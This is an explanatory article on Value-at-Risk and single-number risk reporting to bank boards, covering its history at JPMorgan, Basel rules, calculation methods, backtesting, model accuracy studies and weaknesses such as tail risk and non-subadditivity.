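# Single-number risk reporting to boards, from Value-at-Risk to AI safety scores

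## How trading risk came to be reported to bank boards as one figure

Single-number risk reporting gives an organisation's leaders one figure that stands for many separate risks. Its best-known form is Value-at-Risk (VaR), which large banks have used since about 1990 to describe how much they could lose from trading. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a stated period, at a stated confidence level. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million at 95% confidence expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in twenty. Aggregate safety scores for artificial intelligence, which combine several tests or judgements into one number, grade or level, are similar but much newer.

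A large bank holds many thousands of trading positions. One desk owns government bonds, another has sold options on the yen, a third trades oil, and each knows its own book well. The bank's directors, who meet a few times a year, have to judge whether the combined risk is more than the bank can bear. They cannot do this from a list of positions, so someone has to add up the risks for them. For most of the 1980s, few banks had a good way to do that.

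### From the trading desk to the board

Reports on trading risk become less detailed at each higher level of a bank. The RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999), a handbook from a company that JPMorgan had recently spun off, describes how large banks reported this risk by the late 1990s. Traders see their own positions instrument by instrument, and the hedges against them. The managers of a business unit, such as foreign exchange, see totals for each desk. A risk department independent of the traders gathers the positions from all the units. This can be difficult, and the handbook mentions a large Canadian bank whose risk system drew on 70 other systems every day.

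The head of that department, whom most banks now call the chief risk officer, sends the chief executive and the rest of the executive committee a daily summary of risk across the firm, preferably on one page. The directors get a presentation about once a quarter. Many boards leave closer review to a risk committee, a handful of directors who meet more often and report back to the rest.

The Basel Committee's *Risk Management Guidelines for Derivatives* (1994) set out how an international committee of supervisors thought banks should control derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Under the guidelines, the board approves the main risk policies and decides how much risk the bank will tolerate. Senior managers run the systems that keep the bank within that tolerance, and people whose pay does not depend on trading profits measure the risk. The supervisors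 also asked for reports that directors without technical knowledge of derivatives could easily read. This reasonable request pushed banks towards short reports with few numbers.

Banks act on those numbers through risk limits, which are ceilings on a risk measure. If a desk exceeds its limit, someone must tell senior management, and then either the desk cuts its position or an authorised manager approves the excess. In one RiskMetrics Group example, a business area with a VaR limit of $20 million contains three groups with limits of $10 million, $12 million and $8 million. The group limits deliberately add up to more than $20 million. The three groups are unlikely to have their worst days together, so the business area's VaR should be well below the sum of the groups' VaRs.

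The board approves only the top limits in this structure. For the handbook's sample bank, these are a total of $18 million and separate ceilings for interest rates, foreign exchange and shares. Senior managers then approve the limits for business units, and division managers approve those for desks. Directors therefore control trading mainly through a ceiling stated in VaR, which is only as reliable as the method used to calculate VaR, as JPMorgan found in 2012.

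### What the figure replaced

Before VaR, banks commonly limited trading by notional amount, the sum on which the parties to a contract calculate their payments. In an interest-rate swap with a notional amount of $100 million, one side pays a fixed rate on $100 million and the other pays a floating rate, but neither hands over the $100 million itself. The notional amount is a poor measure of what either side could lose. If interest rates move by one percentage point, a one-year swap gains or loses about $1 million and a thirty-year swap many times that, yet both count as $100 million. A trader who buys a second contract to offset the first doubles the notional total while removing most of the risk.

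Traders relied on sensitivities, which measure how much a position gains or loses when one market price moves a little. Option traders call the most basic of these "delta". Sensitivities are useful to the person holding the position, but they come in different units, so nobody can add a crude oil delta to a yen delta, as Holton points out in *History of Value-at-Risk* (2002). By the 1980s each desk had its own measures, and a bank's managers had no way to combine them.

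VaR measures every position by how much money the bank could lose on it over the same period, at the same confidence level. In the handbook's specimen report for a fictitious "Global Bank", the one-day VaRs of the five business units, at 95% confidence, sum to about $3.76 million. The largest, $1.56 million, belongs to the traders who take positions with the bank's own money. VaR for the whole bank is only $2.25 million, because those traders hold positions that profit when bonds and shares fall, while other units hold bonds and shares that profit when they rise. Neither five separate desk reports nor a list of notional amounts would have shown an executive this offset. VaR was an improvement in this respect, and its later critics rarely proposed going back to the older reports.

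Kenneth Garbade, who developed VaR measures for bond portfolios at Bankers Trust in the 1980s, recognized their limits early. He wrote in 1986 that "the twin goals of breadth and simplicity are seemingly impossible to attain simultaneously". Holton reports that Garbade's papers, which went only to the bank's clients, attracted little attention.

### The 4:15 report

The idea predates JPMorgan's use of it. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the securities firms it regulates to hold enough capital to cover, with 95% confidence, the losses they might suffer in the 30 days it would take to wind up a troubled firm. Holton calls this a rudimentary value-at-risk (VaR) measure and says that firms soon adapted it for their own use. JPMorgan made the figure a daily report to executives. The usual story credits its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, who is said to have wanted the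 bank's risk on one page at the end of each day.

That story rests on recollection. Holton draws on a 2000 article by Till Guldimann, one of the architects of JPMorgan's system. According to this account, the bank built a firm-wide system in the late 1980s. Each day the trading units e-mailed in their sensitivities to several hundred market prices and rates, and the system combined them into a VaR for the whole bank. From 1990, a report giving this figure and the day's profits and losses went to a 4:15 p.m. Treasury meeting in New York and then to Weatherstone. The cover of Holton's working paper asks readers to send in their own recollections, which suggests that the written record was thin.

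May (2009), a former swaps trader at JPMorgan, recalls that in 1989 his manager in London complained that he could not follow all the risks the group was running and asked for a single number. May first used three invented movements in the yield curve, the set of interest rates for different lengths of loan. He calculated how the group's positions would change in value if all rates rose by 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), if the curve steepened by 25, and if its middle bulged upward by 5. He then took the square root of the sum of the squares of the three results. As he collected daily prices, he could replace the invented movements with historical ones. By the end of 1991 he had a figure that the group's daily gain or loss should not exceed on 19 days out of 20, and the group called it Value at Risk.

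May also recalls that in 1994 Peter Hancock, then his boss, still had a separate VaR for each currency but no total. May took a week away from trading to build a spreadsheet that produced the total by 4 p.m., in time for a daily meeting that became known as the 4:15.

These dates are hard to reconcile. An overall figure in 1990 and the lack of one in 1994 could both be true if Hancock was asking only about the swaps business, but May does not say so. The third account comes from Steve Thieke, who usually chaired the meeting. In the RiskMetrics Group handbook, he quotes the chairman's request to be told at the end of each day "what our risks are and how we did", but he gives no date and does not name the chairman. All three accounts come from people who built or ran the system, so it seems safe to accept that JPMorgan had such a report by the early 1990s, though the exact year and Weatherstone's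 exact words remain uncertain.

According to Thieke's description, the legend is also wrong about what the page contained and who received it. The page covered more than 120 risk-taking units in 14 locations. VaR was its unifying figure, but it also listed positions in every major market, limits, and profits and losses, with a commentary in plain English. It went to the corporate office and other senior managers, who could telephone a trading desk the same evening, rather than to the board.

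### From one bank's method to a public rule

In the summer of 1992 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Group of Thirty, a private body of senior bankers, officials and academics, asked Weatherstone to lead a study of derivatives. The committee's report, which made VaR respectable, was published in July 1993, and Mullins (1993) discussed it at an industry conference on 28 July in *Remarks on the Global Derivatives Study Sponsored by the Group of Thirty*. According to American Banker's *Rise in derivatives poses no fundamental risks to market study says*, the report made 24 recommendations, four of them for regulators. The other 20 were for dealers and users of derivatives, and Holton singles out the advice that dealers should value their portfolios daily and assess them with stress tests as well as VaR. A stress test estimates the loss in one described scenario, such as a repeat of the 1987 stock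 market crash, and attaches no probability to it.

In a 1993 survey of 80 derivatives dealers for the Group of Thirty, only 30% used VaR to support their limits, and another 10% planned to. JPMorgan did the most to spread it. Clients had seen the bank's system at a research conference in 1993 and asked to buy it. Guldimann proposed giving the method away instead, and in October 1994 the bank released it as RiskMetrics. According to *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and a free data set on how far prices in roughly twenty markets moved and how closely they moved together. The bank may also have had a political motive. May remembers that, after Procter & Gamble and Gibson Greetings had lost heavily on derivatives, it wanted to persuade Congress that these products did not endanger the financial system.

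Software vendors using the same published method could still produce different VaR figures for the same portfolio. Holton summarises a 1997 test in which Marshall and Siegel gave vendors identical portfolios and market data and asked each for a one-day 95% VaR using the RiskMetrics method. The results hardly differed for foreign exchange contracts, but for interest-rate swaps their standard deviation was 21% of the median.

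Regulators had meanwhile begun to build VaR into their rules. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed that banks use a standard formula to calculate the capital they held against market risk, meaning losses from movements in market prices. Banks objected that the formula was cruder than the methods they already used, since it gave no credit for spreading risk across different markets. Two years later the committee offered to let them use their own models instead. The amendment it issued in January 1996 kept both methods and required banks to comply by the end of 1997 (Basel Committee, *Press Release on Market Risk*, 1996). American regulators went further, requiring any bank with significant market risk to measure it with its own VaR model from 1 January 1998 at the latest (Federal Register, 1996).

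The 1996 amendment tied VaR to risk-weighted assets, which matter again in the 2012 case. A bank calculates these by multiplying each asset by a percentage that reflects its risk and adding up the results. Under the original Basel accord of 1988, a $100 million company loan counted in full, $100 million of home mortgages counted for half, and $100 million of government bonds from a rich country counted for nothing. A bank with all three had risk-weighted assets of $150 million, and it needed capital (chiefly its shareholders' money) of at least 8% of that, or $12 million. To include market risk, the amendment had the bank work out a capital charge from its VaR, multiply the charge by 12.5 (the inverse of 8%) and add the result to its risk-weighted assets. A lower VaR now meant less capital to hold, so banks had a financial reason to prefer a low figure just as regulators let them calculate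 it themselves.

Finally, banks began publishing the figure for investors. Linsmeier (1997), in *Quantitative disclosures of market risk in the SEC release*, traces the SEC's new disclosure rule to the derivative losses of 1994. The agency proposed the rule in December 1995 and issued it in January 1997. Companies could publish VaR, a table of their positions, or an analysis of how sensitive these were to market prices (FindLaw, *Recent Developments in U.S. Securities Laws*). Banks had to comply for financial years ending after 15 June 1997, and by the annual reports for 1998 JPMorgan, Chase Manhattan, Citigroup and others were publishing VaR figures.

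### Credit derivatives and tranches

These rules were written before banks traded credit derivatives on a large scale. The losses of 2007–2008 and 2012 came largely from these and related products, which transfer the risk that borrowers will not repay.

A **credit default swap** works much like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. The sum insured is called the notional amount. The buyer does not have to own the debt.

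A **credit index** bundles credit default swaps on many borrowers, often more than a hundred companies, into one standard contract. Traders use it to bet on or protect themselves against a change in the creditworthiness of the whole group.

A **collateralized debt obligation (CDO)** is a pool of debts, such as corporate loans or mortgage-backed securities. The arranger pays for the debts by selling investors claims on the borrowers' repayments.

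Those claims come in **tranches**, slices that bear losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool of $100 million has a lowest tranche of $5 million and a next tranche of $10 million. A loss of $8 million wipes out the lowest tranche and takes $3 million from the next, while holders of the higher tranches are repaid in full. The super senior tranche is the last to bear losses, and before 2007 banks and rating agencies treated it as at least as safe as AAA, the highest credit rating.

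## How Value-at-Risk is calculated and checked

### What one figure means

To calculate VaR for a book of swaps, shares and tranches, a bank has to estimate how likely it is to lose any given amount by the end of the next day. The possible losses, together with their probabilities, form the loss distribution. VaR is one point on it, which statisticians call a quantile. If L is the loss over the period (a gain counts as a negative loss) and c is the confidence level, then

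VaR(c) = the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ c

At 95% confidence, this is the smallest amount that the loss has at least a 95% chance of staying within.

If a bank's one-day VaR is $10 million at 95% and its model is right, it should lose more than $10 million on twelve or thirteen trading days a year. VaR is the loss at which the worst 5% of days begin. It doesn't measure how bad those days are, so people are wrong when they say, as they often do, that it is the most the bank can lose in a day. A bank that would lose $11 million on each of those days and a bank that would lose $500 million could both report a VaR of $10 million.

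The figure also means little without its confidence level and period, since the same portfolio has a higher VaR at 99% than at 95%, and usually a higher one over ten days than over one. The Swiss bank UBS's *Second quarter 2008 report* (2008) states that the calculation assumes the bank's positions do not change during the period. In practice, traders buy and sell all day, which can make the actual loss larger or smaller.

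### Three methods

Banks estimate the loss distribution in three main ways. A $1 billion portfolio, half in shares and half in commodities, can show how they differ.

The variance-covariance method uses the kind of data in JPMorgan's RiskMetrics release: how far each price tends to move and how closely prices move together. The standard deviation measures how widely daily changes scatter around their average. Suppose it is 1.6% for the shares and 1.2% for the commodities, or $8 million and $6 million on $500 million of each. Correlation, written ρ, runs from −1 (the two always move in opposite directions) to +1 (they always move together). If it is zero, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio is

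σ = √(8² + 6² + 2 × ρ × 8 × 6) = √(64 + 36 + 0) = $10 million

This is 1% of the portfolio's value. The bank then assumes that daily changes follow a normal distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with an average of zero. Under that curve, 5% of results are losses of more than 1.645 standard deviations and 1% are losses of more than 2.326. The one-day VaR is therefore about $16.4 million at 95% and $23.3 million at 99%.

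If the correlation between shares and commodities rises from zero to 0.5, the 95% VaR goes up to $20.0 million, and if they always move together it reaches $23.0 million. According to *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001), a large trading portfolio could contain tens of thousands of positions that depended on several thousand market prices and rates. With 3,000 prices there are nearly 4.5 million pairs, each with its own correlation, so banks had to approximate. The simple form of the method also treats every gain or loss as proportional to the change in price, which is true of shares but not of options.

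Historical simulation uses actual past price changes instead of assuming that they follow a bell curve. The bank applies the price changes from each day in a past period, for example the last 500 days, to the portfolio it holds now. If shares fell by 3% and commodities rose by 1% on one of those days, today's portfolio would have lost $15 million on the shares and gained $5 million on the commodities, a net loss of $10 million. The bank then sorts the 500 results from worst to best. The 95% VaR is the 26th-worst result, because 25 of the 500, or 5%, are worse. The 99% VaR is the sixth-worst.

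This method needs no separate estimate of the correlation, because it uses the share and commodity moves from each past day as a pair. But it uses only the days in the sample, so the simulation won't include a crash if none occurred in the last 500 days.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, the bank generates hypothetical days from a statistical model of how prices move. For each day, a computer draws a random set of price changes from the model, revalues every position and records the gain or loss. After, say, 10,000 repetitions, the 501st-worst result is the 95% VaR. The method works well for options because the computer can revalue each one in full. The bank can also choose a distribution with more extreme days than the bell curve allows. If it uses the bell curve with the standard deviations and correlation above, it gets roughly the same $16.4 million and $23.3 million as before, but with much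 more computing.

More trials reduce the error due to chance. Even if price changes followed the bell curve, a 99% VaR taken from 500 past days would typically miss the true $23.3 million by about $1.7 million, since it depends on only a handful of bad days. With 10,000 random trials, the typical miss is about $0.4 million. That figure does not include any error from the bank choosing the wrong model, which is usually the more serious problem.

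### How the choice of data changes the result

All three methods use past prices, so someone has to decide how far back to go. Suppose the $1 billion portfolio had a daily standard deviation of 0.5% for 400 quiet days and then 2% for the most recent 100. Measured over all 500 days, its standard deviation is 1%, so the variance-covariance method gives a 95% VaR of $16.4 million. For the same positions, a 250-day window gives $21.8 million and a 100-day window gives $32.9 million. A risk manager could defend any of the three, because a longer window contains more data while a shorter one reflects current conditions.

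A bank can also keep a long window but give recent days more weight. In the RiskMetrics method, the new estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 94% of the previous estimate plus 6% of the square of the latest daily change. Suppose the standard deviation is 1% and the portfolio then loses 4% in a day:

new variance = 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 4² = 1.90

The new standard deviation is the square root of this, 1.38%. For a $1 billion portfolio, the 95% VaR rises overnight from $16.4 million to $22.7 million. With equal weights over 250 days, it would rise only to about $16.9 million. It would drop back about a year later, when the bad day left the window, even if nothing happened in the market that day.

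VaR figures that change quickly are awkward for a bank because they can push a desk over its risk limit even when it has not traded. Berkowitz and O'Brien note that regulators also required VaR to reflect market movements over at least a year, which prevented it from adjusting quickly.

Regulators based capital on losses over ten days, but a year of data contains only 25 ten-day periods that do not overlap. Many banks therefore calculated a one-day VaR and multiplied it by the square root of ten, about 3.16. For the $1 billion portfolio, a one-day VaR of $16.4 million becomes a ten-day VaR of $52.0 million. This method also assumes that price changes on different days are independent and equally variable. If a fifth of each day's change tends to carry over into the next day, the ten-day figure should be about $62 million.

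UBS calculated its one-day and ten-day VaR separately, so its report allows a rough check of the square-root rule. In the second quarter of 2008, its investment bank had an average one-day VaR of 117 million Swiss francs (CHF) at 99% confidence. The rule would give a ten-day VaR of CHF 370 million, but UBS reported an average of CHF 313 million. The bank warned readers that they could not infer one figure from the other.

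### JPMorgan's published measure

A US bank supervisor described JPMorgan's published VaR as the average of the worst 33 of the last 264 days. This is historical simulation with an unusual last step. By the standard definition, the bank's 95% VaR would have been the 14th-worst of the 264 results, not an average.

This works because, on a bell curve, the mean of the worst 12.5% of results is 1.65 standard deviations below the overall average, which is practically the same as the 95% quantile, at 1.645. An average of 33 days is also steadier than a single day's result, which may be why the bank preferred it.

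Market prices have fatter tails than the bell curve, meaning that very large moves are more common, and this makes the two measures diverge. The table compares the bell curve with a common fat-tailed alternative, Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In both columns the $1 billion portfolio has a daily standard deviation of 1%.

| Measure | Bell curve | Fat-tailed distribution |
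|---|---|---|
| 95% VaR | $16.4 million | $13.6 million |
| Average of the worst 12.5% of days | $16.5 million | $15.2 million |
| 99% VaR | $23.3 million | $26.2 million |

With fat tails, the average is about 12% higher than the 95% VaR it replaces. It is closer to a 96% VaR, so a bank that used it should see exceptions on somewhat fewer than one day in twenty. The 95% VaR itself is lower than under the bell curve, because a fat-tailed distribution with the same standard deviation has more days with very small gains or losses, as well as more days with extreme ones. A bank that assumed the bell curve would therefore overstate its 95% VaR and understate its 99% VaR.

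Unlike a quantile, the average also changes when the most extreme losses get larger. If the worst day in the sample had been $33 million worse, JPMorgan's measure would have risen by $1 million, while the loss on the 14th-worst day would not have changed. Statisticians call this kind of average Expected Shortfall, which regulators later chose to replace VaR.

### Backtesting

A bank can check its VaR only against later results. In a backtest, it compares each day's VaR with the next day's gain or loss and counts the exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeded VaR. Fees and trades made during the day complicate the comparison because they also affect a trading desk's results. UBS excludes both, so it compares VaR only with gains and losses on the positions it held the evening before.

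If a 99% VaR is accurate, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and a bank should expect 2.5 of them in 250 trading days. Luck will produce more in some years and fewer in others. Provided that one day's result has no influence on the next, the binomial formula gives the probability of exactly k exceptions in n days when each day has a chance p:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

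An accurate 99% model has an 8% chance of no exceptions in 250 days, a 26% chance of exactly two and an 11% chance of five or more. An accurate 95% model is expected to have 12.5 exceptions over the same period, and its chance of having none is about three in a million.

The Basel Committee's 1996 framework sorted banks into three zones by the number of exceptions in 250 days at 99% confidence. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow, and ten or more in the red. The zone affected how much capital the bank had to hold. In the green zone, the charge for market risk was normally three times the bank's average ten-day VaR. In the yellow zone, supervisors could raise the multiplier by 0.4 to 0.85, depending on the count, and in the red zone it went up to four.

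The next table applies the binomial formula to an accurate model and to two that understate risk.

| True rate of exceptions | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89% | 11% | less than 0.1% |
| 2% | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 3% | 13% | 65% | 22% |

An accurate model almost never ends up in the red zone, so supervisors can be confident that a bank with ten exceptions has a problem. A green-zone result is much weaker evidence that a model is accurate, because a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still has a 44% chance of landing there. One year contains too few bad days to separate a good model from a mediocre one.

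A longer record would make it easier to tell accurate models from inaccurate ones. With 1,000 days of data, a supervisor who flagged any model with 15 or more exceptions would flag an accurate model about 8% of the time and miss one with a 2% exception rate only about 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and by then the bank will have different positions and perhaps a different model.

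Counting exceptions also leaves out their timing. Three exceptions in one week are treated the same in the Basel zones as three spread over a year, but they are far more dangerous because the bank may have to absorb the second loss before it has had time to sell anything or raise money after the first. A run of exceptions also suggests that the model has not adjusted to a more turbulent market. Statisticians therefore test separately whether an exception on one day makes another more likely on the next.

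### How accurate the banks' models were

Banks kept their daily trading results secret, so for years researchers tested VaR methods on invented portfolios. Berkowitz, an academic, and O'Brien, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, obtained the one-day 99% VaR figures and actual trading results of six large US banks. The data run from January 1998 to March 2000, with a slightly earlier start for one bank. To protect the banks' identities, Berkowitz and O'Brien express every amount in standard deviations of the bank's own results.

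Berkowitz and O'Brien found 16 exceptions over 3,640 bank-days, when accurate models should have produced about 36. For four of the six banks, the average VaR was from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank exceeded on one day in a hundred. These models looked very safe by the Basel count, and one bank had no exceptions.

But 14 of the 16 exceptions came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. In those three months the banks exceeded their VaR on 3.6% of days, more than three times the intended rate. The rest of the sample had two exceptions in more than 3,200 bank-days, when about 33 would have been expected. The models overstated risk in quiet markets and understated it in the crisis, and the average rate of 0.4% over the whole period hid both errors.

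Losses that exceeded VaR could be many times larger than it. One bank's worst day in the autumn of 1998 was a loss of 16.4 standard deviations, and its figures imply a VaR of about 1.0 standard deviation that day. A director who took VaR to be the most the bank could lose would have been wrong by a factor of about sixteen.

Berkowitz and O'Brien then compared the banks' models with a much simpler one called GARCH. It forecasts tomorrow's volatility from the bank's recent gains and losses rather than its positions, and gives more weight to the latest results, much as RiskMetrics does with prices. It produced 43 exceptions, close to the expected 36, with a lower average VaR at five of the six banks. It also reacted faster. For four of the five banks that had exceptions, its VaR was 80% to 250% higher during the three crisis months than in the three months before. The five banks' own figures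 ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher.

This is a poor result for systems that drew on thousands of prices, but the comparison isn't quite fair. For the first 165 days, Berkowitz and O'Brien fitted the GARCH model to the same days it was supposed to forecast. The model also had 20 exceptions in the crisis, against the banks' 14, although most of them were smaller. And since it takes no account of positions, it could not reflect the risk of a large trade that a desk made that morning. Its success shows mainly that the banks' models were slow to respond to changing markets.

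Banks overstated their risk partly for technical reasons, even though a higher VaR meant more capital. The trading results in the study included fee income, which made losses smaller, while VaR left it out. Some banks also calculated VaR separately for different kinds of risk and then added the figures up, as if every market would have its worst day at once. Regulators required this addition across the main categories when banks measured them separately. In UBS's accounts for the second quarter of 2008, for example, the investment bank's average ten-day VaRs for shares, interest rates, currencies and commodities add up to CHF 517 million, but UBS reported CHF 313 million after allowing for offsets between them.

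*Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (Manganelli, 2001), a conference response from the European Central Bank, adds that the rules gave banks another reason to report a higher VaR. Supervisors penalised a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few. Moving from the green zone to the red zone raised the capital multiplier by a third, from three to four. A bank that could stay in the green zone by raising its VaR by less than a third would therefore hold less capital than it would in the red zone, and would avoid a difficult discussion with its supervisor.

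In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) collected daily figures from the annual reports of Canada's six largest banks. Losses exceeded the banks' 99% VaR on two of 7,354 trading days, when the expected number was 74.

Overstated VaR is a poor measure of risk for a board, even though it may look prudent. A figure that is normally two or three times too high can stay above the losses for years while the actual risk doubles, so a clean backtest record is less reassuring than it appears. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern at several large banks a decade later. Their VaR was highly conservative before the financial crisis, but during the crisis exceptions were too frequent and clustered. GARCH-based measures were again the most accurate in the crisis. These studies describe models from the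 late 1990s and 2000s, and banks have since changed their methods, so the numbers apply to that period.

### UBS's exceptions in 2007 and 2008

In the third quarter of 2007, UBS's losses exceeded its 99% VaR on 16 days, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. These were its first exceptions since 1998. A quarter has about 65 trading days, so an accurate model should have produced fewer than one exception. Ten in a year are enough to put a bank in the red zone.

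Other banks also had trouble that quarter, though less. FX Markets reports that Credit Suisse, also using a 99% VaR, had seven exceptions, after two in the first half of the year. Bear Stearns had ten, but it used a 95% VaR, which would normally produce about three a quarter.

UBS reported another 11 exceptions in the second quarter of 2008, all in the first half of the quarter, when about 30 trading days should have produced none or perhaps one. By then it had removed its hard-to-sell US mortgage positions from both VaR and backtesting. During the quarter it also removed certain student-loan securities from the backtest because they had become hard to trade, but kept them in the VaR that it used to control risk. There is a reasonable case for such exclusions, since a position without a reliable daily price cannot give a meaningful daily result, but they meant that the backtest covered less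 of what the bank owned.

The 11 exceptions occurred even though credit markets were recovering. UBS blamed an unprecedented narrowing of credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay compared with safe ones. Markets that had moved together also stopped doing so. A bank that holds a bond and has bought protection on a similar one expects the gain on one to cancel the loss on the other. If the gains and losses no longer match, the bank can lose money even as the market improves. UBS acknowledged that its VaR had not accurately captured the relationships between some of its positions, particularly in credit.

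The choice of data probably contributed, because UBS calculated VaR from five years of market history. In the spring of 2008, that history mostly covered the calm years before the crisis, and its correlations had just stopped holding.

The ten-day VaR of UBS's investment bank rose from CHF 299 million at the end of March to CHF 388 million at the end of June. Towards the end of that quarter, UBS changed the model to treat the credit spreads of derivatives, indices and bonds as separate risks. Interest-rate risk, which included credit spreads, was by far the largest component of VaR, and UBS said it would have been largely unchanged without the change to the model.

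## What Value-at-Risk leaves out

### Losses beyond the cut-off

Because VaR leaves out the size of losses past the cut-off, it can miss a very large risk entirely, as a simple contract shows.

Suppose a bank sells insurance against some event for a premium of $10 million. There is a 0.9% chance that the event happens and the bank has to pay out $1 billion. The 99% VaR of this contract shows no loss, because the bank makes money in 99.1% of cases. At 99.5% confidence, the VaR is $990 million.

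If the bank sold ten such contracts on the same event, it would collect $100 million and risk losing $9.9 billion. The 99% VaR would still show no loss, so a VaR limit would not stop a desk from selling an eleventh. The desk would look profitable in nearly every period. Selling credit default swaps on very safe borrowers, or options that pay out only in a crash, works in much the same way. The seller earns a small, regular income in exchange for the risk of a rare, very large loss.

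When the Basel Committee asked for comments on new capital rules, seven academics warned in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) that a bank could use options to move losses past the Value-at-Risk cut-off, which would lower its capital requirement without breaking any rule. They also questioned the 99% level. A bank should expect to exceed that level of loss two or three times a year, whereas regulators want banks to hold capital against failures that should almost never happen.

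In April 2008, a few weeks after the rescue of Bear Stearns, the hedge fund manager David Einhorn told an investment conference that VaR was like an airbag that works all the time except in a car accident (*Private Profits and Socialized Risk*, Einhorn 2008). The comparison is a little unfair, since an airbag has no other use, while VaR helps a bank compare desks and set limits on ordinary days. It is still a valid warning to a director who wants to know whether the bank could fail.

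### How a VaR limit can change what a trader does

So far the positions have been fixed, but a trader who has to stay within a VaR limit can choose positions to suit it. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models what a rational trader would do. The investor in the model is risk-averse, wants as much wealth as possible at the end of a period, and can buy protection against any market outcome at its market price. The limit sets a floor for final wealth, and the probability of ending below it must be at most, say, 1%.

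A 99% Value-at-Risk limit caps the probability of losing more than a set amount at 1%, but it doesn't cap the size of the losses beyond that amount. Insurance against a crash costs the most, because a dollar is worth more when everyone is poor than in a boom. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst 1% uninsured.

A Value-at-Risk limit can make the worst outcome worse. Suppose an investor would end up with $110 in normal conditions, $85 in a downturn (4% probability) and $70 in a crash (1%). To stay above a floor of $90 with 99% probability, the investor needs protection only against the downturn. Paying for that protection leaves the investor with a little less than $110 in normal conditions and a little less than $70 in a crash.

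A Value-at-Risk limit can also lead to gambling. Basak and Shapiro found that when markets fall and the floor is almost out of reach, an investor's best choice is often to hold more shares than someone with no limit would, in the hope of getting back above the floor.

In their calculations, a VaR limit made the investor's losses in the worst states 1% to 10% larger than they would have been with no limit. They also compared the VaR limit with a cap on the present value of expected losses below the floor. In many of the cases they considered realistic, losses in the worst states were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under this cap. These results are better evidence that VaR is a poor choice of limit than that a VaR limit is much worse than none.

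The result also assumes that traders can buy protection against each outcome separately, which real traders cannot do, and that prices move smoothly, without sudden jumps. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that adding jumps leads the investor to insure against the worst outcomes too, which reduces the problem. But an investor who underestimates the jumps breaks the VaR limit without realising it. The theory gives a good reason to expect traders to push losses past the cut-off, but it can't show how many do.

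### When two bonds look riskier than one

A bank's limits assume that its total risk is no greater than the sum of its parts. VaR does not always behave this way.

Take two bonds from unrelated companies, each of which loses 100 with probability 4% and otherwise loses nothing. Either bond alone has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95% VaR is 0. For the pair, the probabilities are

P(no loss) = 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%

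P(lose 100) = 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.68%

P(lose 200) = 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16%

The chance of no loss is below 95% when the two positions are combined, so the pair's 95% VaR is 100, even though each position alone has a 95% VaR of zero.

Expected Shortfall, the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, gives a more sensible answer. For one bond, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which it loses 100 and another 1% in which it loses nothing, an average of 80. For the pair, they consist of the 0.16% with a loss of 200 and another 4.84% with a loss of 100:

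(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) / 5 = 103.2

This is well below the 160 that the two bonds would have separately. The table adds a third portfolio, in which the bank puts all its money into one of the companies.

| Measure at 95% | One bond | Two different bonds | Two bonds from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Expected Shortfall | 80 | 103.2 | 160 |

VaR makes the concentrated portfolio look safer than the diversified one, even though the concentrated portfolio is 25 times as likely to lose 200. A trader with a tight VaR limit would have a reason to choose it. A bank could also reduce the diversified pair's reported VaR to zero by moving one bond to another desk and adding the two desks' VaRs.

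Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a good risk measure should have. If X and Y are the losses on two portfolios and ρ is the measure, they are:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least as large as Y in every outcome, then ρ(X) ≥ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: adding an amount k of safe cash reduces the risk by k, so ρ(X − k) = ρ(X) − k.
- Positive homogeneity: a position λ times as large has λ times the risk, so ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ above zero.
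- Subadditivity: combining portfolios creates no extra risk, so ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

They called a measure with all four "coherent". VaR has the first three but fails subadditivity, while Expected Shortfall has all four.

VaR is subadditive if price changes follow the bell curve. Daníelsson and colleagues note that this is also true of a wider family of distributions, called elliptical. Subadditivity fails mainly for positions with a small chance of a large loss, such as individual bonds, tranches and sold options. A bank that holds mostly shares and currencies may never encounter this failure, but a bank with a large credit business could.

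Some researchers don't accept that subadditivity is essential. Someone who owns two different bonds has a higher chance of losing something than someone who owns only one, 7.84% against 4%, and VaR correctly reflects this. That might be enough for someone who cares only about how often losses occur, but a board also has to care whether the bank loses 100 or 200.

### Risks missing from the data or the model

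Both VaR and Expected Shortfall depend on the prices that go into them, and some risks leave no trace in past prices.

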